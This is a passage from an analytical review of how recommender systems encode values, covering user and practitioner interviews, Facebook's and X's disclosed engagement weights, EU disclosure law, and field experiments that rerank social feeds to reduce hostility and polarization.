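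Practitioners and users sometimes meant different things by the same word, such as "fairness". A practitioner could report a good score for fairness between items to a user who was asking about fairness between users. Practitioners had also taken measures on privacy and trustworthiness that users considered insufficient. Chen and colleagues attribute these tensions partly to unequal power and partly to differences in the two groups' goals and how they judge success.

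The list of metrics in Bauer and colleagues' review shows how few of these values researchers routinely measure:

| Value discussed in the interviews | Examples of named metrics in the review | Papers using at least one, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Precision, recall, nDCG | 38 |
| Diversity and novelty | Intra-list diversity | 3 |
| Fairness | Gini index, equal opportunity for unpopular items | 2 |
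| Privacy | None | 0 |
| Transparency | None | 0 |
| Trustworthiness | None | 0 |

The zeros don't prove that researchers or companies neglect these values. A company can protect privacy with a rule that limits data collection, rather than with a metric to improve. One of the 57 papers proposed a metric for the quality of explanations, which bears on transparency, but the table leaves it out because the metric was the paper's own. Still, a team that compared two systems using only the popular metrics wouldn't notice if users trusted the winner less.

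Thirty interviews can show that such disagreements exist, but not how common they are among users of platforms like Meituan, which had about 510 million customers in 2020. The study also can't show which values people would have named unprompted, because the researchers brought a list of values. Someone who cared most about low prices might have talked about privacy only because an interviewer raised it.

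The study's interviews did not include restaurant owners or other merchants, so it offers no direct evidence of what providers consider fair. A restaurant owner might want as much exposure as a similar restaurant nearby, or only enough to stay in business, and these would require different metrics. Practitioners can't find out which one merchants want by imagining their answers, just as they can't find out what users think of privacy that way.

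### When answers and choices differ

Even when people give a clear answer, it may not help much in choosing a metric. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand asked people to compare lists from three common algorithms and say which recommender they would like to use in future. People were more satisfied with lists they found diverse and less satisfied with lists they found novel, and their satisfaction predicted which recommender they picked. Researchers often group diversity and novelty together as "beyond accuracy" qualities, but in this experiment, increasing both would have had opposing effects on satisfaction.

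The people in that study judged lists in front of them, while those in *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2023) first said how much they cared about relevance, diversity and novelty, and then chose from recommendations. The paper reports that the displayed items were less relevant and less diverse than those stated preferences called for. People made up for the shortage of relevance by rarely choosing items with very low relevance, but they disproportionately chose items that added little diversity, which widened the gap between the diversity they had asked for and what they chose.

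The paper's explanation is that people seem to have overstated their wish for diversity. To support this, it reports that those who asked for less diversity chose more of the recommended items. The explanation is plausible, since liking variety sounds admirable.

But the explanation assumes that when people's choices and answers conflict, the choices show what they really want, which is the assumption behind revealed preference. A diner may like having a long menu and still order her usual dish. Her order doesn't show that she was wrong about wanting variety, because she wants it in what the restaurant offers, not necessarily in what she eats. The evidence for the explanation is also consistent with her case. If a system gives someone who asks for variety more items outside her usual tastes, she will probably choose fewer of them, even if she likes having them there.

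A user and the system may also mean different things by "diversity". Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) studied how people perceive diversity under three classes of metric, including one based on item labels, such as genre, and another based on the content itself. These two can disagree, because songs in the same genre can sound very different. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites work by Dokoupil and Peska which found that users' perceptions of a system's objectives differ substantially from what the system optimises. If so, a user who moves a slider towards "diverse" may get a list that she wouldn't call diverse, and then ignore most of it. An analyst would wrongly conclude that she had exaggerated her wish for diversity, when the metric didn't match what she meant by it.

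How researchers ask can also matter. In another study, Dokoupil and colleagues designed four interfaces for stating how much one cares about relevance, diversity and novelty, to compare the effects. A person who has to divide 100 points among the three can give more to diversity only by giving less to relevance or novelty. If she can rate each one separately, she can rate all three highly, and then a team can't use her answers to decide what to do when the metrics conflict. Some researchers avoid such abstract questions by asking people about individual posts or inviting them to workshops to help define the metric.

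## What companies have disclosed about their own ranking targets

Companies seldom publish the metrics they use to judge their recommender systems, but a few have published the scores they use to rank posts, and employees have leaked others. These records are the best evidence of values that companies encode intentionally, because someone at the company had to decide how much each kind of behaviour should count. Some records also include the reasons for these decisions.

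### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. He cited research linking contact with friends to well-being, and expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook then had to decide which interactions were meaningful. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* described its points system, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had disclosed:

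| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Comment, message or reshare that Facebook classed as significant | 30 |

Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, and one with 10 likes and 4 significant comments earned 130. In effect, Facebook treated the effort people put into an interaction as a sign that it was meaningful, so a long exchange of insults between relatives could earn as many points as a friendly conversation.

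Facebook also used the points to evaluate changes. In 2020 its staff wanted to extend a change that had reduced false posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo obtained by the *Journal*, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if it materially lowered meaningful interaction.

According to the documents, Facebook's staff also hoped the formula would reverse the 2017 decline in commenting and resharing. Zuckerberg may have cared about both well-being and activity, but either could justify rewarding comments, so we can't tell from the points alone which mattered more.

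Merrill and Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* in 2021 that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, because posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged. It cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. In September 2020 Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each.

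The dispute over angry reactions was at least partly about values. Facebook had originally given reactions a high weight because they were associated with engagement, and nobody had found that angry reactions were an exception. The staff who wanted the change objected to what else the weight was promoting. The change could also be described as correcting a measurement, since an angry click was a poor sign of a meaningful interaction.

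### Twitter's ten weights

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the most important disclosure was the formula for weighing different kinds of engagement, which no major social media platform had published before. Twitter kept the formula in a separate file from the code because it changed the weights so often, and it had already revised the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

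For each post it might show someone, the system predicted the chance that she would respond in each of ten ways. It multiplied each chance by a weight and added up the results. These are the revised weights, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also covered, with each one divided by the weight of a like:

| Predicted response | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
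|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reposts it | 1 | 2 |
| Replies | 13.5 | 27 |
| Replies, and the post's author responds to the reply | 75 | 150 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to something | 12 | 24 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to something | 11 | 22 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
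| Mutes or blocks the author, or asks to see less | −74 | −148 |
| Reports the post | −369 | −738 |

A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes (13.5 / 0.5). Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it. These predictions add 0.15 + 0.135, or 0.285, to its score. Another post, which she has a 10% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to, gets 0.05 + 0.405, or 0.455. Other things being equal, the second post ranks higher, although she is three times as likely to like the first.

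Giving replies a larger weight than likes looks like a judgement that conversation matters more than approval. This fits a post published by TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning toolkit, in which Twitter's engineers described the core function of the timeline as serving "the public conversation". But Twitter also gave a technical explanation in the notes it published with the weights. Engineers originally chose the weights so that each kind of response would contribute about equally to the average score. People reply to posts much less often than they like them, so replies needed a larger weight. Twitter said it had since adjusted the weights from time to time to improve its "platform metrics".

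The notes don't identify those metrics, so readers can't tell why Twitter chose the weights in its published ranking objective. Twitter may have made a reply worth 27 likes because that set of weights maximized time spent on the service, or because it maximized user satisfaction.

Twitter seems to have halved the value of a reply soon after publishing it. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, puts the value of a reply at 27 reposts and a like at half a repost, which makes a reply worth 54 likes.

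Twitter's formula gave a reply the same weight whether it was friendly or hostile. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an outside analysis, concludes that the formula amplified conflict without anyone at Twitter wanting it to. The large negative weights worked against this, since a 1% chance of a report lowered a post's score as much as a 27% chance of a reply raised it. But they helped only when a reader was likely to report, mute or block, and many people who enjoy an argument do none of these.

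The formula seemed to give no credit when someone merely paused over a post while scrolling, and Narayanan approved of that omission. People can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share, and a system that rewards staring will show them more of those things.

### X's disclosures in 2026

X published new code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks. But X left out the weights, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the company cited "security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of transparency, because outsiders can't use them to audit the system.

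*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the working weights that X released on 13 August. A like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5, ten times the weight of a like. The largest positive weight was 20, for copying a post's link to share it. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by a marketing agency, points out a comment in the code explaining that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people do it. X has therefore confirmed that the weights express its values, but those values can't be read directly from the weights because they also reflect how common each action is.

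The weight for a report was −234. Some readers divided this by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note to correct them. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, so an actual report doesn't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score. People are, on average, more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so the risk of a report would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another outside reading of the code, calls the 468 figure a myth.

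Reporting a post does not cancel 468 of its likes, but that ratio roughly describes the trade-off X has chosen. Suppose X could show either of two posts to a thousand people, and the only difference is that the first would get 468 more likes and one more report. If X's predictions are accurate, the posts will have the same average score. X may have chosen a weight of −234 for reports so that a rare signal would affect the score, but someone still had to decide how large that effect should be, and so how many people's mild enjoyment could outweigh one person's complaint.

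Several other settings concern the people who write posts:

- X can lift a post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed, provided fewer than 1,000 people have seen it.
- If the same author has several posts in contention, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%.
- Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75% of their scores.
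- When two people follow each other, the weight of a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

The first two give more people a chance to be heard, much like the exposure rules Singh and Joachims proposed, but X didn't define a fair share or publish a score for how close it comes to one. The fourth followed a change in July that Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, presents as a way to help people see more from profiles they follow. It mainly helps posts the reader is likely to answer, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes, so a friend's holiday photo that she would enjoy without replying gains little.

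### How quickly the numbers date

The August weights had changed by early December. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about that month's release, Mick reports that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. The penalty for "not interested" equalled 86 likes in August and 79 in December, so it shrank relative to likes, although Mick describes it as bigger.

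In the December release, X also now labels posts that seem intended to attract replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies don't count when it ranks such a post. So X doesn't want every kind of reply, and had presumably found that its formula was encouraging the wrong ones. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force, because one of the switches that control it isn't public.

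In October Musk announced a larger change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish reading it. Finishing a long article may be a better sign of interest than a like. But time spent looking doesn't show whether a reader is absorbed or appalled, and Narayanan had welcomed the absence of this kind of signal in 2023.

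Even the fullest release, X's August code, is incomplete. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, says it omits the trained model, the instructions given to some of the AI systems that assess posts, the advertising auction and several cut-offs that X had replaced with a dummy number. Outsiders also need to know whether the live service runs on the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite independent reviewers to check this.

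### Commercial considerations

None of the weights above mentions money, but a platform can favour its own income in other ways. Narayanan found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by paying subscribers by between two and four. (This needn't mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect of a score depends on what else is competing for a place.)

In its public explanation of recommendations, Spotify says that commercial considerations may influence them in some cases, but it gives no numbers. It calls listeners' satisfaction its priority. In its Discovery Mode programme, artists and labels can nominate songs for Spotify to promote in certain settings, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams.

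A listener who reads Spotify's disclosure learns that some of her recommendations may be there partly because they are profitable, but not which ones, or how much enjoyment Spotify would give up for a given amount of revenue. X's file gives exact numbers but, unlike Spotify's disclosure, few reasons. Readers need both the numbers and the reasons to know whose interests a system serves.

### The argument from retention

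Companies that defend engagement often point to retention, arguing that people eventually leave a service that isn't worth their time. Twitter's engineers argued similarly in the TensorFlow post, reporting that people were more likely to come back when the timeline showed the most relevant posts first, which they attributed to people finding Twitter "more useful, informative, and fun". They also cited surveys in which users were more satisfied with the ranked timeline. The surveys are better evidence, since people may also return out of habit.

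*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of what the industry knows. It reports an eight-hour workshop in which 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, along with former employees of another platform, refined 20 propositions and sought consensus on them. The participants found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also concluded that platforms can increase retention further by adding other signals, such as estimates of an item's quality and surveys asking people whether they want to see particular items.

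Even a company that cares only about retention has reason to look beyond clicks. In 2022, Meta's analytics team reported that when Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but over about a year their use recovered and then rose above its earlier level. Facebook would have rejected the change if it had relied on a short test that counted visits.

This supports preferring long-term retention to this week's clicks. It is weaker support for treating retention as a measure of value to users, because people may stay on a service they wish didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on average, American university students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. All of these students would count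 as retained users, so staying can be a poor sign of benefit. The study doesn't show that a different ranking would have made them happier, because it measured the value of having the app at all.

Retention also changes the role of the other signals. Suppose a platform adds survey answers to its ranking because this brings people back more often. The platform would reject a change that made people more satisfied but let them finish sooner and visit less. Satisfaction would count only as far as it served retention, even if the company truthfully told the public that it ranked posts by what people said they wanted.

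### What the law makes companies disclose

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria behind their recommendations, which criteria matter most, and why. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on *profiling*, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Platforms commonly comply by offering a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

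The duty to give reasons is the most useful part for finding out what a company values, because a list of weights doesn't include reasons. But the law requires companies to disclose the criteria that order the items, not the metrics they use to decide whether a new version is better. A platform could describe every signal honestly without mentioning that it launches only changes that increase time spent.

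Enforcement has been slow, and much of it concerns other duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, over misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days* reports that in January 2026 the Commission extended an order requiring X to keep documents about its algorithms until the end of the year. That month the Commission also widened an investigation into whether X had dealt with the risks of its recommender systems. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, was addictive and breached the Act.

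In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. The court ordered Meta to keep users' chosen feed in place. A company can therefore offer an alternative feed while designing its app so that few people keep using it.

EU law lets the profiled feed remain the default. Australia's government wants to make algorithmic feeds opt-in instead (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*), but this was still a plan in September 2026. Meta and other companies object that people say they prefer a feed without algorithmic ranking but always engage less when they get one.

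This revealed preference argument can't settle which default is better for people, because engagement would also fall if people saw less of what they couldn't resist. Experiments that change people's feeds can provide more evidence. Neither default is neutral. A chronological feed gives more space to whoever posts most often, which may favor a news agency over a friend who posts once a month.

### Letting users choose

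Platforms have recently begun to offer more detailed choices. Instagram started testing a tool called Your Algorithm for its short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore feed in April 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that the tool reached the main feed in June. It shows people the topics that Instagram has inferred from their behaviour and lets them correct the list. Facebook went further in October by adding a chatbot that lets users explain in their own words what they want to see, as Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested".

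These tools let people's stated preferences directly affect the ranking, so someone trying to stop watching diet videos can now say so. They also partly address the complaint that engineers decide what is good for everyone else. But they take input only from the person receiving the recommendations, so a small publisher can't use them to ask for a fairer share of attention.

Cunningham and colleagues report that controls over ranking often get little use, but that the choices people make with them agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. The controls therefore provide good information, but only about an unusual minority of users. Usage may be low partly because older controls had little effect. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) studied more than 20,000 YouTube users and found that pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't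 recommend channel" prevented 43%.

Low use of the controls doesn't prove that people are happy with the default, though a company might take it that way. Some surely are happy, but others won't know the controls exist, or will have tried them once and noticed no difference. The company's own weights still determine what all of these people see first.

The company also has to decide how much a request should count when someone's behaviour contradicts it, and how to judge whether the control works. Suppose a woman asks Instagram for fewer celebrity videos, sees fewer, and spends ten minutes less a day on the app. The control has succeeded if the metric is satisfied requests but failed if it is time spent.

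## Field experiments that change what a feed is ranked for

Disclosures show what a company ranks posts by, but not what would happen if it ranked them by something else. Researchers have tested this by comparing feeds ranked for different targets, mostly on X and mostly without the company's help. If the choice of target changes what people see, feel or believe, it encodes values through its effects, whatever its designers intended. These experiments vary the ranking target, not the metric a company uses to judge new versions of its feed. The two are closely connected in practice, because a company that launches whichever version raises engagement will end up with a feed optimized for engagement.

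### Engagement compared with what people say they value

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, about a month before the company published its ranking weights. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each user followed, as in a chronological feed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see posts like it. Because both feeds came from the same moment, comparing them separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choices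 about whom to follow.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much posts in the chronological feed varied. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD moves a post from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

| What the researchers measured | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
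| Anger expressed by authors, political posts only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

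The engagement feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people should be more likely to return to a feed that makes them feel good.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement feed than with the chronological one, so by revealed preference they preferred the engagement feed. Their stated preference for it was only slight overall, and they said they liked its political posts less. People may enjoy political fights and be embarrassed to admit it, but the survey asked about particular posts, which gives them less opportunity to flatter themselves than a general question about whether they like calm discussion. The evidence against ranking by engagement is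 also limited to political posts, and a fall of 0.18 SD is modest, so plenty of people wanted the political posts Twitter picked for them.

The choice of ranking also affected which accounts people saw. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data for a subset of 376 people, split equally between left and right. Elon Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and in the engagement feeds of 179. Six news organisations, including the Associated Press, the BBC and Fox News, were among the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feeds, but none was in the top ten for the engagement feeds. Accounts tended to gain from engagement ranking if they posted agitating material or if Musk replied to them or reposted them. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this difference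 disappeared once the researchers controlled for such factors. These are correlations, so they can't prove what caused any account's gain. The reanalysis does cover how the ranking treats publishers, which the survey of readers left out.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed for each person. A post scored 1 if she wanted to see posts like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts she had rated, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and its posts made people happier.

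However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by people's political opponents and posts that attacked people's own side. Suppose a Democrat rates three posts: a Democrat insulting Republicans, a Republican insulting Democrats, and a Republican calmly defending a tax cut. If she wants only the first, her new feed will contain one insult instead of two, but it will also lose the only post that might have taught her something about the other side. The researchers found no significant difference between the engagement feed and the stated-preference feed in how posts made people feel about either party.

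A study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. As Milli and colleagues describe it, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism works differently from favouritism by race or religion. People may click on posts by members of their own race without thinking and disapprove of this on reflection, but they may avoid political opponents deliberately, so asking them what they prefer would only confirm that choice. This is plausible, but the studies covered different platforms, so something else could explain the contrast.

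Replacing clicks with survey answers may remove one set of biases but leave another. A feed ranked by stated preferences reflects what each reader wants for herself. That might satisfy someone who follows the liberal model of democracy, but someone who follows the deliberative model wants people to hear opposing arguments whether they ask for them or not.

With only three possible scores, many posts tied, and the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side instead of at random. This may be a workable compromise, since it greatly reduced hostile posts without giving people more posts from their own side, and the researchers' values affected the ranking only where a reader's answers gave posts the same score. These results all come from a pool of about twenty posts per person, around half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could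 search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side, and people might want to see those.

People's ratings can also miss harms they are in no position to notice. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment that Jason Burton and colleagues published in 2026. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000, half liberal and half conservative, then stated their beliefs about the topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

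- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side, to imitate a personalised engagement feed
- by approval from both sides, which they call *bridging*
- by how likely the posts were to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

The personalized feed left people's beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any of the other four feeds, yet people rated its posts as more insightful. A platform that switched from counting clicks to asking readers which posts were insightful would therefore have kept the personalized feed. The bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and the feed chosen for accuracy improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also reports a controlled experiment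 in which combining engagement and personalization increased polarization. People in Burton's experiment were instructed to read three posts on a topic, so the effect may differ greatly in size on a real platform, where people scroll past hundreds.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran the first large experiments on real feeds. They replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or reduced the number of posts from politically like-minded sources. The results, published in 2023, showed that the chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and reduced their engagement. None of the feed changes had a detectable effect on people's political attitudes or on *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other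 party, as distinct from disagreement about policy.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

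Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta studies. Switching it on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists were 27% more likely.

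Gauthier and colleagues think the effects differ because of whom people follow. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found while it was on, so they continued to see many of the same posts. If so, a chronological feed is a poor guide to what people would see if they had never used the algorithm, including in the audit by Milli and colleagues. But most people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, so the effects may instead differ because these people reacted differently from everyone else. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality.

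Neither switch affected affective polarization, but X's algorithm did change people's opinions about a war and a criminal investigation. A team that measured only polarization would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect.

### Ranking for less hostility

A chronological feed is a crude test of whether ranking matters, because it removes the old ranking target without replacing it with a better one. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostility directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election and gave them a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded.

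An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method in detail:

1. The extension sent each person's feed to the researchers' server, which picked out posts about politics or social issues.
2. A large language model checked each of these for eight features: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of other people, a wish to keep away from opponents, and biased treatment of political facts.
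3. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.
4. For some people the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others it inserted extra ones. Two control groups kept their original order.

The study lasted ten days, and the extension left everyone's feed in its original order for the first three. The researchers measured affective polarization with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Each effect is about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years. The true effects could be much smaller, since the uncertainty range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

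People also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling when the extension hid hostile posts, and more so when it added them. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Nearly three quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

Bluesky, a smaller platform, lets outsiders build entire feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an experiment on Bluesky by William Brady and colleagues. For eight weeks around the same election, 2,000 partisan users saw one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological one, or one that reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. The engagement feed showed people more moral outrage and political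 content than the chronological feed, and made them think their network was more hostile to the other party. It didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. The third feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady describes the third feed in terms of "representativeness" and says, "We're not making any claims about what is good or bad." But a feed can represent posts or people. A chronological feed represents posts, so it favours frequent posters, whereas Brady's team thought that people's voices should be more equal. That is an attractive judgement about fairness between providers. Northwestern University also describes the design as lowering the probability of toxic posts and raising that of constructive dialogue, and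 neither aim is neutral.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), began as a competition for researchers to propose rankings that might benefit society. After judges assessed the entries, the organisers picked three, added two of their own, and tested all five on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension altered people's feeds from autumn 2024 until early 2025, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

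- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software made by Google's Jigsaw unit detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved items down for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mostly with posts in which people took positions that their side is not known for, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.
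- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 reliable news outlets on subjects each person already read about, up to 15% of the feed.

The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combines how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other with how comfortable they are having friends in each. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap in warmth, measured on a feeling thermometer, shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40.

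People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on an index of whether they had recently had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

In the table, a dagger marks results that would be unlikely if the ranking had no effect (less than a 5% chance).

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
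|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Overall, as the paper reports it | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

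Stray and colleagues also found a small rise in general trust in other people, but no significant change in the remaining survey measures: well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. The designers of Add News wanted it to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not.

The fall in polarization is probably real, but the evidence is not conclusive. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and with that many tests a result this strong will sometimes appear by chance. The 1.5-degree change on the thermometer, which the paper's summary highlights, falls just short of the usual standard for significance when taken alone. Polarization fell under all five rankings, which supports the finding, but the researchers compared all five with the same control group. If that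 group happened to become unusually polarized, every ranking would appear to reduce polarization.

### Whether a social gain costs engagement

Platforms have a reason to resist such changes if hostile posts keep people scrolling. Stray and colleagues conclude from the increase in time spent on X that a ranking can improve some social outcomes without necessarily hurting a business that depends on engagement.

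That conclusion is justified, within limits. The ranking Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization and increased time on X by about half a minute a day. This suggests that X's own ranking was not the best available compromise between reducing polarization and increasing time spent (in economic terms, it was not on the *Pareto frontier*). The researchers don't know why time spent rose on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit.

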